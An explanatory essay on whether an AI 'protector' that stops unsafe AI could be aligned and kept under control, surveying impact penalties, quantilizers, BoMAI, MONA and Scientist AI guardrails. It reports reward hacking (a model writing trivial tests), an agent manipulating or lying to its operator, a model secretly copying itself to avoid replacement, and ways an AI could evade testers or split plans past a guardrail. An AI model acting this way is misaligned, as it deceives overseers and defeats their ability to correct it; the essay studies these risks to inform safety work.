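Under a short mandate, people can define unsafe AI crudely, for instance by the size of the training run. Developers will find ways around the rule as their methods improve, but people can rewrite it when the mandate comes up for renewal. An indefinite mandate requires a definition that still works for minds nobody has built yet. Tegmark's Gatekeeper, for example, would have to decide whether high-speed copies of researchers' brains count as a superintelligence. If they don't, it would have to decide again once the copies started improving themselves.

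An indefinite mandate also requires the AI's goal to specify how much freedom may be given up for safety. A goal with only a success threshold gives freedom no weight, so the AI would read everyone's letters if this cut the yearly risk from 0.006 to 0.005 per cent. Its makers could forbid particular intrusions, but they would have to think of them beforehand. They could instead give privacy a value of its own, but then somebody would have to choose the number. Legislatures regularly make such choices, and make them badly, but they can revise them later.

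Changes in human values are probably the worst of these problems. If the protector keeps its founders' values, people in 2500 will live under rules they may find barbaric. If it follows whatever people value at the time, it can satisfy its goal by changing what they value. Yudkowsky's list of faults includes an AI that alters people's brains so that nobody notices the cars are pink. Goertzel's rule forbids doing what most people would oppose, but a protector could obey it by making people oppose less. People could watch for this over ten years, but after many generations there might be nobody who remembers what earlier people would have objected to.

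The makers might try to settle all this at the start by writing a very detailed goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that they could. In its model, a designer gives an agent an imperfect description of his or her preferences. The agent knows its environment thoroughly and chooses the plan that scores highest on that description. The paper compares this agent with one that knows nothing, such as a robot with an untrained network, which would fall over and lie there. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does catastrophically worse than the one that knows nothing, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about those preferences.

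The theorem covers fixed goals defined by outcomes rather than by the AI's actions. "No unsafe AI ever gets through" is one such goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when somebody optimises hard for it. It argues that under strong optimisation the developer's real benefit can fall as the AI's score rises, and that this plausibly happens by default.

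Both arguments favour a mandate that people can revise, but a capable enough AI could bring about the catastrophe in its first year, before anyone could revise its mandate. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. For a protector, that means limiting the scope of the mandate as well as its duration.

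### A narrower job for the same ten years

Suppose the mandate lasts ten years. The protector might have to guard only the controls of nuclear weapons, or it might have to stop every kind of unsafe AI everywhere. If an unsafe AI could get through by any of n independent routes, each with a chance q of being breached in a given year, the chance of holding all of them for T years is (1 − q)^(nT). Guarding twenty routes for ten years is then as demanding as guarding one route for 200 years. In both cases, a 99 per cent chance of success requires a yearly risk of about 0.005 per cent on each route. Real routes are neither independent nor easy to count, but the calculation shows that a short, broad mandate can push a satisficer towards as much control as a long, narrow one.

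Arbital's *Limited AGI* also explains that an AI with limited tasks may need only limited physical and mental abilities, so its makers can stop it from ever searching for dangerous plans instead of trusting it to reject them. But general intelligence doesn't come in separate modules. An AI that can think about cars and planes probably uses the same machinery for both, so its makers can't turn down only the part that thinks about planes. Similarly, a nuclear guard clever enough to foresee how a superintelligence might attack would probably understand a lot about everything else. Nearly any goal also gives the AI some reason to acquire more ability.

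Yudkowsky would therefore put limits in the goal itself. The AI shouldn't improve itself or take control of resources beyond what the task requires, and it should ask its users before developing new technology. "What the task requires" is a real limit when the task is painting cars, but for a protector with a broad mandate it is no more of a limit than the Gatekeeper's "as little as necessary".

### Low impact

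Another approach is to penalise the AI for changing the world. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the hope that the AI will then avoid drastic plans simply because they are drastic. The AI's makers wouldn't have to list every bad side effect, an enormous job that would fail if they forgot even one.

Arbital's *Low impact* sketches a way to write this down. The makers estimate how the world would go if the AI did nothing, and subtract a penalty for any expected departure from that:

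score of a plan = success at the task − μ × E[d(world with the plan, world if the AI does nothing)]

Here d measures the distance between two possible worlds, E is the expected value, and μ sets how much impact matters compared with success. If μ is zero, the AI ignores side effects, and if μ is too high, it does nothing useful.

The entry describes several ways in which this could go wrong:

- After curing cancer, the AI kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was.
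- It edits its programmers so that they behave as if it had never acted.
- It notices that any action at all will eventually change the weather, so that every plan has much the same impact, and concludes that it may as well cause a hurricane where one would be useful.
- Two AIs serve as each other's backups. Each calculates that if it did nothing the other would do the job, so neither counts itself as having any impact.

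An AI with a simple picture of the world might behave well in training and discover the weather argument only later, when it is much more capable.

Most of these faults get worse when the job is to prevent a catastrophe. If the protector did nothing, a hostile AI might destroy the world, so saving the world is an enormous departure from the baseline. Arbital notes that an AI carrying out a pivotal act could have reason to choose a plan that probably wouldn't work, or to compensate for success by raising the risk of disaster back to its previous level. The makers could exempt the effects of success from the penalty, but they would then have to separate the effects they want, such as people surviving, from those they don't, such as a police system that never switches off. That requires a judgement about what is good, which measuring impact was meant to avoid.

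The measure might still be useful for deciding what to ask people. The protector could list all the large effects of a plan, biggest first, and wait for its operators to approve them. A ten-year protector could get approval from the government that appointed it. The makers of a permanent one would also have to say who its operators will be in 500 years, and how it should tell a legitimate government from a group that has seized its controls.

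Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed with Yudkowsky's approach in a comment on Yudkowsky's list of open problems. He would have a person reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn from these decisions to avoid such plans, so no one would need an exact formula for impact. He suspected that Yudkowsky underestimated how much of this work ordinary machine learning could do. Current language models understand requests such as "just paint the car" very well, which favours Christiano, but they may not act on that understanding when it conflicts with finishing the job.

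Experiments haven't settled the matter. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that existing impact measures work only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, which are small artificial environments made of squares. The AI must observe the whole state of its world, which it can't do on the open internet. Later work on language-model agents has mostly tested them for risky behaviour instead of giving them a goal that avoids it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several such tests, including one in which a language model imitates real tools so that researchers can observe dangerous actions safely. The same paper reports an attempt to correct small agents by training them on examples of mistakes. When a new task left it unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions had learned to ask. This result is discouraging for anyone who expects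 a protector to check with its operators before a drastic step, although the agents were small and the training may have lacked examples of good questions.

### Mild optimisation

An AI that tries as hard as possible to keep its impact low may be dangerous, because it might freeze everything within reach to prevent change. Arbital's *Mild optimization* instead describes an AI that paints one car pink, keeps the side effects fairly small, and then stops, without seeking tiny further improvements in either. Such an AI would also be less likely to find any flaw its makers had left in the impact measure.

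A satisficer isn't mild enough, because a plan with a 99.999999 per cent chance of success passes a 95 per cent threshold however extreme it is. The satisficer may also build a maximiser to do the job, since that would pass too. In the entry's terms, satisficing is consistent but not stable, because the AI approves of its own way of choosing but also approves of more extreme ways. This is a problem in a protector, which might decide that the easiest way to stop unsafe AIs is to build a stronger AI and tell it to stop them by any means.

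Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" ranks a range of ordinary plans and picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent, instead of taking the best plan it can find. A plan that would come up once in a million random choices can then come up at most once in ten thousand. If such a plan would be a disaster, using the quantilizer once is fairly safe. But even a mild optimiser like this benefits from a short mandate, because a protector that chose a new plan every day at that risk would have about a 31 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, and disaster would be almost certain within 200.

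According to Arbital, a quantilizer will also tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very unlikely as things stand, because it avoids steering the world too precisely. People would install a protector because they thought survival was unlikely without one, so a quantilizer choosing among ordinary plans might never pick one strong enough to ensure it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, argues that satisficers and quantilizers probably aren't worth the lost performance, because they limit all of the AI's planning. An ordinary company may well prefer other safeguards. A protector's makers might accept a large loss of performance to get an AI that can stop, but not so large that the AI misses the systems it is meant to catch.

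Nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory rule. Arbital's *Other-izing* describes the open problem of finding a way to choose that neither maximises nor satisfices, that an AI with limited computing power can follow, and that the AI won't replace with something more extreme. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* presents a later research programme to design AI that doesn't maximise any objective. Its proponents argue that the usual approach wrongly assumes some function exists that would make an AI behave morally if maximised.

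### An agent with a one-episode horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, 2019) describes an agent limited in both time and scope, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards it with a number between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the agent receives no reward for the remaining time.

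The agent chooses its actions only to raise its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all its rewards for that episode are final. Taking over the world would therefore not raise its reward, even if it knew how to do it. This indifference to what happens after the deadline is the main safety feature here, though it would be a serious fault in a protector operating in the outside world.

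BoMAI begins by learning from a human mentor, who takes over episodes less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include correct models of the world and of how the mentor acts. Such a set of hypotheses is so large that no real computer could run the agent.

The safety proof also needs an assumption about memory. The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, and that it could trick the operator into having somebody change that number later. If nobody had ever tampered with the computer, nothing in the agent's experience would contradict this belief. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory during an episode. They assume that any accurate hypothesis in which the agent's actions affect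 its reward through the outside world needs more memory than the truth, because it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. If this assumption holds and the penalty for memory is severe enough, the agent will probably settle on harmless hypotheses eventually.

The proof only covers the agent's behavior after it settles down, but the agent could be dangerous on the first day. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make complex plans. As evidence for the memory assumption, they found that the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. They present this as a proof of concept.

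In the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen offered prizes for good criticism and received a lot of it. Christiano showed that the original rule for weighing hypotheses would give bizarre results over any realistic length of time. Cohen conceded the point, and the version published in 2020 uses a different rule. Christiano also objected that the agent gives answers that look good to a human but may not be good. He wrote that anyone who relied on it in a complicated world full of people with less restricted AI advisers would "quickly be left behind".

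Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind if this produced higher rewards. If the operator asked whether some symptoms needed emergency treatment and the right answer was yes, BoMAI would say no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room. Wei Dai also feared that BoMAI might win over the operator with a bad but very persuasive set of ideas, which the operator would then spread. Cohen replied that BoMAI would have no reason to choose ideas for their effects outside the room, so an accidental catastrophe was unlikely. He suggested having a second person watch the operator and end the episode at any sign of hypnosis. Wei Dai answered that if people kept fixing each form of manipulation and trying again, they would be more likely to hit on a catastrophic one eventually.

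BoMAI couldn't stop dangerous AI itself, because it is indifferent to the world it would have to protect. It could advise people who do that work. They might ask it how to detect hidden data centres, test the answer outside, and return with better questions. But the operator has to judge each answer before opening the door, and nobody could judge a plan for the next 200 years in one afternoon.

Its makers also couldn't turn BoMAI into a protector by letting it out and giving it a ten-year episode. It would have ten years to seize control of its own rewards, and every reason to start early. Keeping it in the room but dropping the episode limit would fail too, because it could persuade the operator to go out and arrange better rewards for later. If the design is safe, it is because the agent cares only about rewards it receives before it can affect the outside world, which can't be true of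 a protector.

### Foresight from the overseer

Later work has applied short horizons to real language models, without the sealed room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to consider only the immediate reward for each step, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later:

chosen action = the action with the highest (immediate reward + overseer's approval)

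Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it, judges each step by the rewards expected from later steps as well as the immediate one. This gives the AI a reason to prepare for later cheating. An AI trained by the MONA method has no such reason, because rewards from later cheating don't count towards the present step.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so trivial that almost any program would pass, so its measured score rose while the quality of its programs stayed low. With MONA, it scored lower but wrote much better programs. MONA also prevented cheating in a simple grid world where the agent could block a camera and then get credit twice for one job. The overseer didn't have to spot the cheating in either case.

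The method doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, for example by flattering the overseer. The agent also won't learn excellent strategies that people can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues meant the method for AI with strongly superhuman abilities. They advised against using it to train the systems of early 2025, because those systems weren't yet dangerous enough to justify the loss in performance.

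A protector would need such abilities. MONA would let overseers limit the protector's horizon to a day at a time without ending its mandate each day. But they would have to judge each action before they knew how it turned out, because when Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, the cheating could return. So the overseers couldn't reward the protector for a year in which no unsafe AI got through. They could reward only precautions whose need they could see for themselves at the time.

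## Is a limited protector easier to align than a permanent guardian?

A limited protector is probably easier to align than a permanent guardian, mostly because its job is narrower. The end date helps much less, since an AI could make the worst mistakes on its first day.

### Yudkowsky's case for a task AI

Arbital gives three reasons, besides finite goals, why a safe task AI might be easier to build than a safe sovereign. A task AI can ask its users what they mean, both before and during the task. Its makers can limit its powers to what the task needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. And a task is easier to describe than everything people value. It is hard to explain "cure cancer" to an AI so that it doesn't kill patients or cause other harm, but doing so doesn't require explaining what a good society is.

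A limited protector would avoid much of the work required by "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's best-known proposal for a sovereign AI's goal. Under this proposal, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would then act on the result. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, point out that this could mean modelling the values of everyone on Earth, and how those values would change as people influenced one another. The AI would also have to behave safely before it had enough computing power to finish the calculation.

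Yudkowsky thinks that building a task AI instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that a sovereign is a lot harder. But he allows that nearly all the difficulty may be in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, and to keep doing it, in which case a sovereign might be only 1 per cent harder. He also advises people to think about sovereigns first and list every problem they find, because those who start with task AIs may rule out problems too early.

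Asking the users helps only if the AI notices that an order is ambiguous and the users have time to think. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that some missile-defence systems give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. A protector could wait a week for answers before burning GPUs, but not while fighting off a hostile AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy also discuss APACHE, a program that advises doctors. If doctors get used to acting on its recommendations automatically, the program in effect decides the treatment. A protector's operators could easily fall into the same habit, especially if following its advice protected them from blame.

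Limiting the AI's powers also suits some protective jobs better than others. Arbital describes a "behaviorist genie", which understands the material world very well but models human minds only crudely or not at all. It would be poor at manipulating its users but might still be able to disable chips. An AI that polices developers, however, needs to understand people because it has to guess what they are hiding.

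### Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe AI Nanny may require solving all the problems of building a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI that reliably keeps goals that are good for humanity even as it makes itself far more intelligent. Sotala and Yampolskiy are also unsure that a nanny's goals would be easier to define than those of a freer AI, because once the nanny took control, it would need precise goals that made it stop other AIs without harming human interests.

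David Althaus's post *LINK* (2011) brought Goertzel's proposal to LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov said the nanny seemed even harder than Friendly AI, because it has much the same difficulties and must also grant a specific wish.

Goertzel had already heard that objection by 2011 and called it "wholly implausible". An AI that radically rewrites itself has to keep its goals through every rewrite, which raises hard philosophical and technical problems. Its makers also face uncertainty they can probably never remove, because they are creating something massively more intelligent than themselves. The nanny would be only mildly superhuman by his standards and would not rewrite itself, so he regarded building it as "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project.

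His confidence depended on the kind of AI he expected. He thought it would be fairly easy to turn an AI into a nanny if it had explicit goals that its designers could write down, like OpenCog, a system he was working on. He accepted that it might be much harder with an AI that closely copied the human brain, if its designers poorly understood how it worked. Today's leading systems are closer to the harder case, because they are large neural networks that get their aims from training, and nobody can simply open one and edit a list of goals.

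If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, a team that could build a safe nanny could also build a Friendly AI. A nanny may still be worth building, because the team might not know which future to aim for. This uncertainty was a large part of Goertzel's reason for waiting, and of MIRI's.

The objection is also strongest against a nanny with as many duties as Goertzel's, which include abolishing disease and respecting public opinion. A protector that shuts down a list of data centres has to meet far fewer of the requirements for a Friendly AI. Its makers still have to get it to carry out the shutdown safely, but they don't have to decide how it should govern the world.

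### What an end date removes

In another reply to Althaus, the LessWrong user jimrandomh took a middle position. The user approved of freezing an AI's intelligence below superintelligence for a short time, as a step in development and testing, but argued that an AI with capped intelligence and full control of the world would have most of the safety problems of a Friendly AI.

An end date helps most with keeping the AI's goals stable. A protector that doesn't rewrite itself can't lose its goals that way, but it also gives up the chance to become much more intelligent. Goertzel describes this as a sacrifice that people would make temporarily, which makes sense only if the protector's job ends. But jimrandomh points out that the AI's values can shift even without rewriting, because the world changes and so do the concepts the AI uses to understand it. A short mandate leaves less time for these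 shifts.

If the AI misunderstands its orders from the start, an end date only limits how long it acts on the mistake. Goertzel admits that this is a tough problem with no perfect solution. His nanny is supposed to be open-minded when thoughtful people say it has misread its goals, but he concedes that it might misread that instruction too. He would want people to test the nanny before giving it much power. That is sensible for any protector, but a small-scale test can't show how an AI will behave once nobody can stop it.

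The AI could also manipulate people from the first day. Goertzel's rule against doing what most people would oppose has several loopholes, according to jimrandomh. Whether people object to an action depends on how it is presented. The AI could choose actions too complex for anyone to understand, or split an outrageous plan into steps that each look innocent. People might also come to trust it so much that they stopped objecting to anything. An end date may help with this last loophole, because that much trust probably takes years to build, but a clever AI could use the others within a week.

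People can also manipulate the AI. An AI that accepts corrections can accept bad ones, which jimrandomh called a security hole. One remedy would be to let the AI accept corrections only from a small group of exceptionally good thinkers, as long as they stayed sane and kept their values in extreme old age. The same people could probably serve for all of a ten-year mandate, but a 200-year mandate would require either very long lives or a safe way to choose replacements.

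### Predicting instructions instead of asking for them

In an exchange below Arbital's entry on task AI, Christiano argued that an AI could safely predict most of its users' instructions without asking for them. He imagined a genie that behaves safely as long as it consults people, then changed it to consult them only occasionally. The rest of the time, this "pseudo-genie" predicts what they would say and acts as if they had said it.

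His reason was that a genie that has to ask people about every medium-term or long-term decision would soon need more of their time than they have. They may need AI advisers to help them decide, and those advisers will need human decisions too, so the work could grow exponentially.

Christiano's weak claim was that a pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the original genie would have failed too. His strong claim was that, with sensible users, a wrong prediction that led to catastrophe would have to be an obvious blunder. An AI doesn't need a complete theory of human values to predict that its user won't give an order that gets the user killed. Smaller errors would make it do things that people didn't quite want, but he saw no reason why they would make it pursue alien goals. He set aside one exception, in which the AI believes it is in a simulation where a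 hostile superintelligence is about to replace the user, and so predicts the superintelligence's orders.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim, but he doubted that the AIs people ought to build would predict well enough at the most critical moments. He thought it was plausibly much easier to get a cautious AI to make a burrito with few side effects than to get it to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano doubted that limiting side effects was the easier problem.

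Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth, which holds white ones. The prediction is reasonable given what the AI has seen, but the person finds it absurd. The tenth barrel stands for the parts of people's values that their earlier answers don't reveal.

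Yudkowsky also worried that small errors could add up. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in each round that the user would say something vital. Predicting that the user won't say it is right 99 times out of 100, so an AI that always predicts the most likely reply would never include it. But if the rounds are independent, a real user would have a 63 per cent chance of saying it at least once in 100 rounds. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a good predictor would detect that the remark was overdue, but he thought a system with only partial understanding might not.

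The most important instruction a protector receives could be "stop now". On almost any given day, though, its overseers are most likely to tell it to carry on, so an AI that acted on a daily prediction of their instructions might never stop. Christiano's design reduces this danger because it still consults real people sometimes. If it consulted them on a random 1 per cent of days, they would wait about 100 days on average for a chance to stop it. A fixed end date helps because it doesn't depend on the AI's predictions.

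Modern language models predict everyday human reactions well, which supports Christiano's view. But a protector's hardest decisions would involve weapons, governments and kinds of AI that nobody has seen. People's past reactions are a poor guide to those cases, so the protector should at least ask people about them.

### The case for a sovereign

At least one alignment theorist believes a sovereign would be easier to align than a restricted AI, though most people in this debate expect it to be harder. The restricted AI that MIRI had in mind would be vastly superhuman in one field, such as designing microscopic machines, but its makers would have to keep its thinking inside that field. The theorist thinks this may be harder than finding one general method by which an AI can work out what people want and pursue it.

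This view has some support, because rules for low impact and mild optimisation are hard to write. But the general method has to be right, because the sovereign would apply it to everything. The makers of a task AI can at least look at its first result before giving it a second order.

Wei Dai compared the two approaches in *AI Safety "Success Stories"*, which rates several ways AI might turn out well. A "sovereign singleton" takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values. A "pivotal tool" performs one limited but decisive act and then waits for further instructions. The "interim quality-of-life improver" depends on governments agreeing to hold back dangerous AI while people use safer, limited AIs to cure diseases and solve other problems.

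| | Sovereign singleton | Pivotal tool | Interim quality-of-life improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | High | Low | Low |
| Difficulty of making the AI safe | Very high | Medium | Low |
| Reliance on human safety | Low | High | Medium |
| Lead over rival AIs that it needs | High | High | None |
| Needs strong global coordination | No | No | Yes |

"Human safety" seems to mean how far people can be trusted to use the AI well, without becoming malicious or making foolish decisions. The ratings are Wei Dai's subjective estimates. One commenter found the human-safety row confusing and thought the pivotal tool should be rated low there. A low rating would be reasonable if the tool did one job and its owners then dismantled it. But Wei Dai expects that people would need several years or decades after the pivotal act to solve alignment fully, and is unsure how they could do that work safely.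 If the tool also had to protect them while they worked, its operators would keep their power for all that time.

### When the operators are the danger

For Yudkowsky, the main disadvantage of a task AI is the power it gives its operator. An operator who can order the AI to shut down a dangerous laboratory may also be able to order it to shut down a newspaper.

Goertzel had heard the complaint that the nanny's developers might secretly program it to obey only them. He replies that this would be risky for the developers, because anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. That risk is a weak safeguard, and it disappears once the nanny can protect the people who control it. He also suggests an open, international and democratic project, which is better because outsiders could look for a secret override before anyone switched the nanny on.

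An end date limits misuse only if somebody other than the operators can enforce it. The end date may even encourage the operators to use the AI for their own purposes while they still can. Restricting what the AI can do is a more reliable protection. An AI that can only measure data centres' electricity use and report it to several governments is not much use for a coup, whoever controls it, but it can't stop anyone who ignores the reports.

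### Scientist AI, a guardrail without goals

The most limited design is the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would understand the world without pursuing any goals in it. Cohen also helped design BoMAI, but unlike that agent, a Scientist AI would not seek rewards.

It has two parts. A world model produces many possible theories to explain the data and gives more weight to those that are short and predict the data well. An inference machine, which is a neural network, then answers questions by approximating an average over the theories:

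P(harm if the AI acts) = Σ P(harm if the AI acts, according to a theory) × P(that theory is true)

Suppose the Scientist AI gives one theory a 90 per cent chance of being true, a second 9 per cent and a third 1 per cent. Under these theories, an action has a 0.1, 5 and 90 per cent chance of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is about 1.4 per cent, and most of it comes from the least likely theory. An AI that used only the most likely theory would put the risk at 0.1 per cent and might go ahead.

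Developers can use the Scientist AI as a guardrail by having it check each of an AI agent's actions before the agent takes it. It estimates the chance that the action would break a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation of the rule. If the chance is above a set threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. This avoids some of the difficulty of interpreting the rule correctly, because nobody has to choose a single meaning of "harm" in advance. The guardrail also rejects requests based on contradictory or almost impossible assumptions, because probabilities that depend on an impossible event are undefined and a clever agent could exploit them to get any answer.

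Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the Scientist AI from developing goals. It trains on a fixed set of data, so it can't improve its score by changing the world. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Users can ask what would happen if its answer had no effect on events, so that it can't favor a prediction that would come true only because it was made. Finally, a theory with hidden instructions would have to be longer than one without them. Each extra bit halves a theory's initial weight, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make it start out 1,024 times less likely. Bengio and colleagues expect these measures to work but want more research on whether goals could still emerge.

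A guardrail without memory could approve a harmful plan if an agent split it into harmless-looking steps, as jimrandomh feared the nanny would. To prevent this, its users would have to include the agent's earlier actions in every question. They would also need a very strict risk threshold for an agent that acts often, because a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, would cause about one such harm a day.

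People could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question, as Bengio and colleagues explain. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that question-answering AIs were a lasting solution, because such AIs are fairly easy to convert into agents and their owners have strong incentives to do it. Bengio accepts that a technical solution isn't enough. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

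In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero to build Scientist AI (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero has recruited a board of prominent people to help it keep the technology from becoming a tool of domination. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says he is worried by signs of self-preservation in AI agents. In one experiment, a model that learned it was about to be replaced secretly copied its code into the system where the new version would run. A protector with that tendency would be hard to retire on any date.

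LawZero planned to begin with open-source models and then scale up, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). The original proposal would also start with existing language models, adapting them as imperfect guardrails. It would later train a Scientist AI from scratch, because models that learn to imitate people may also pick up human-like goals. In July 2026 the organisation published a formal safety case, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes as a mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. The safety case addresses the central worry about hidden goals, but it is not yet a working guardrail.

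A guardrail would be awkward to use on a protector, because nearly any action against a dangerous AI risks some harm, and so does doing nothing. If the guardrail counts only the harm from acting, it may block the protector when people need it most. If it also counts the harm from not acting, somebody has to decide how much damage is acceptable to prevent a greater danger, and the guardrail can then allow drastic measures.

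A guardrail also can't stop an AI that doesn't have one. A developer can leave it out to save money, or a criminal can run a downloaded model without it, and the Scientist AI will never check what those systems plan to do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that treaties and regulations can't remove this danger entirely, and that people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue system. They want to use the Scientist AI to help find out whether anyone can build such an agent safely.

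## Could an AI carry out a protective mandate faithfully and indefinitely?

Even if somebody solves alignment and builds a protector that at first does exactly what its makers intend, it could later go wrong through goal drift, a gradual change in what a system aims at or how it interprets its aims. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the strongest case that people could prevent this. It argues that once human-level AI exists, people could build AI-run institutions that would pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. One of its examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is close to a protector's job.

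They claim that this is feasible, but say little about whether anyone is likely to do it. They regard the arguments about storing a goal and defending the institution as solid, but admit that they can't identify and rule out every way an AI's values might change.

The argument assumes that people have solved alignment and that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically, for example because most of the great powers agreed to set it up. Dominance makes alignment easier. If nobody else can run a competing AI, the institution doesn't need superhuman systems and can use slow, expensive methods, such as studying each system's internal workings in detail. Its AI's values also only need to be close to the founders'. An AI that stops every flagrant use of a banned weapon can still do its job if it gets a few borderline cases wrong. A real protector might never reach this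 position, because rivals could become stronger. But if a protector can't stay faithful even with these advantages, it is very unlikely to do so without them.

### Storing the goal

Past regimes that hoped to last forever had to rely on people, who die, change their minds and rebel. Software doesn't age, and an institution can copy it. Finnveden and colleagues also think an institution could store far more of what its founders wanted than a written constitution can. The Bible, for example, doesn't record what its writers would have thought about the dilemmas new technology creates. An institution could keep a whole mind, either an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders or a computer copy of a founder's brain, and ask it about each new case.

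Keeping the data intact is the easiest part. A computer can store many copies of the data and use the most common version, so the chance that random damage changes the result falls exponentially with the number of copies. Calculations can be protected the same way, by having several machines carry out each step and using the majority result in the next. Longer calculations have more chances for error, but the number of repetitions per step only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. A trillion-step calculation needs roughly twice as many repetitions per step as a million-step one.

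Keeping several copies protects against errors only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages every copy inside it, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently ending civilisation this century. They think AIs could survive most such disasters, because even if an asteroid filled the sky with dust for years, the AIs could run on nuclear power or stored energy. A protective AI might therefore survive a disaster that killed all the people it was meant to protect.

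### Learning without drifting

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but it doesn't prevent changes that come from running the program correctly on new information. A protector needs new information all the time, because developers will keep finding new ways to build and hide dangerous AI. Learning it could change the protector's goals if they aren't stored separately from its knowledge. People's values seem to run through their habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and a neural network's goals may do the same.

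*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) suggests that a partial separation may be possible. It reports a "safety circuit" that causes a model's safe behaviour but makes up less than 2 per cent of its features, the separate patterns that researchers can identify in its internal activity. The proposed method protects this circuit while the model modifies itself to perform better. This might slow goal drift, but a protector's safety circuit would presumably still rely on a representation of the world produced by the parts that change.

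Finnveden and colleagues don't count on any such separation. They would limit how long each AI has to drift. The institution would often reset its systems to a thoroughly tested version. A system that needed long experience for its work would have less experienced supervisors, which might not understand everything it did but could block catastrophic actions. For the most important decisions, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original AI and tell it only what it needed to know. Finnveden and colleagues accept that treating AIs this way would raise serious ethical problems if AIs can be harmed.

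The institution would also test its systems in simulated crises. The testers would be at least as capable as the systems they tested, so they should notice any clue that a crisis was simulated. But a disloyal AI could wait for a signal that testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number so large that nobody knows how to factor it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision whenever such a signal appears, and tools for reading the AI's internal computations.

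If drift is random, several copies can outvote one that has drifted. Suppose three copies judge whether a project is dangerous, and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

P(wrong majority) = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If each copy is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of eleven copies would be wrong only about six times in a million. But if all the copies make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 5 per cent of the time, however many of them vote. And if every copy misjudges the same 1 per cent of projects, adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below 1 per cent.

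Copies of one AI have the same training, so they probably share many of their errors. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having AIs with slightly different backgrounds vote, but only as a remedy for drift that is effectively random. A protector also has opponents who will look for these shared errors, and a disguise that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

### The same words in a different world

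The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, and courts now use those words to forbid some punishments that the drafters accepted. A protective AI could likewise keep the text of its mandate unchanged but enforce something quite different from what its founders intended.

Suppose the founders forbid any AI that is far more capable than the best humans. Five hundred years later, the best humans have brain implants and can outthink any machine the founders feared. The protector might conclude that the limit has risen and allow much stronger AIs, or it might conclude that the implants are forbidden AIs and start removing them. The rule's wording allows both readings. The founders never considered the case, so even a perfect record of their views may not contain an answer.

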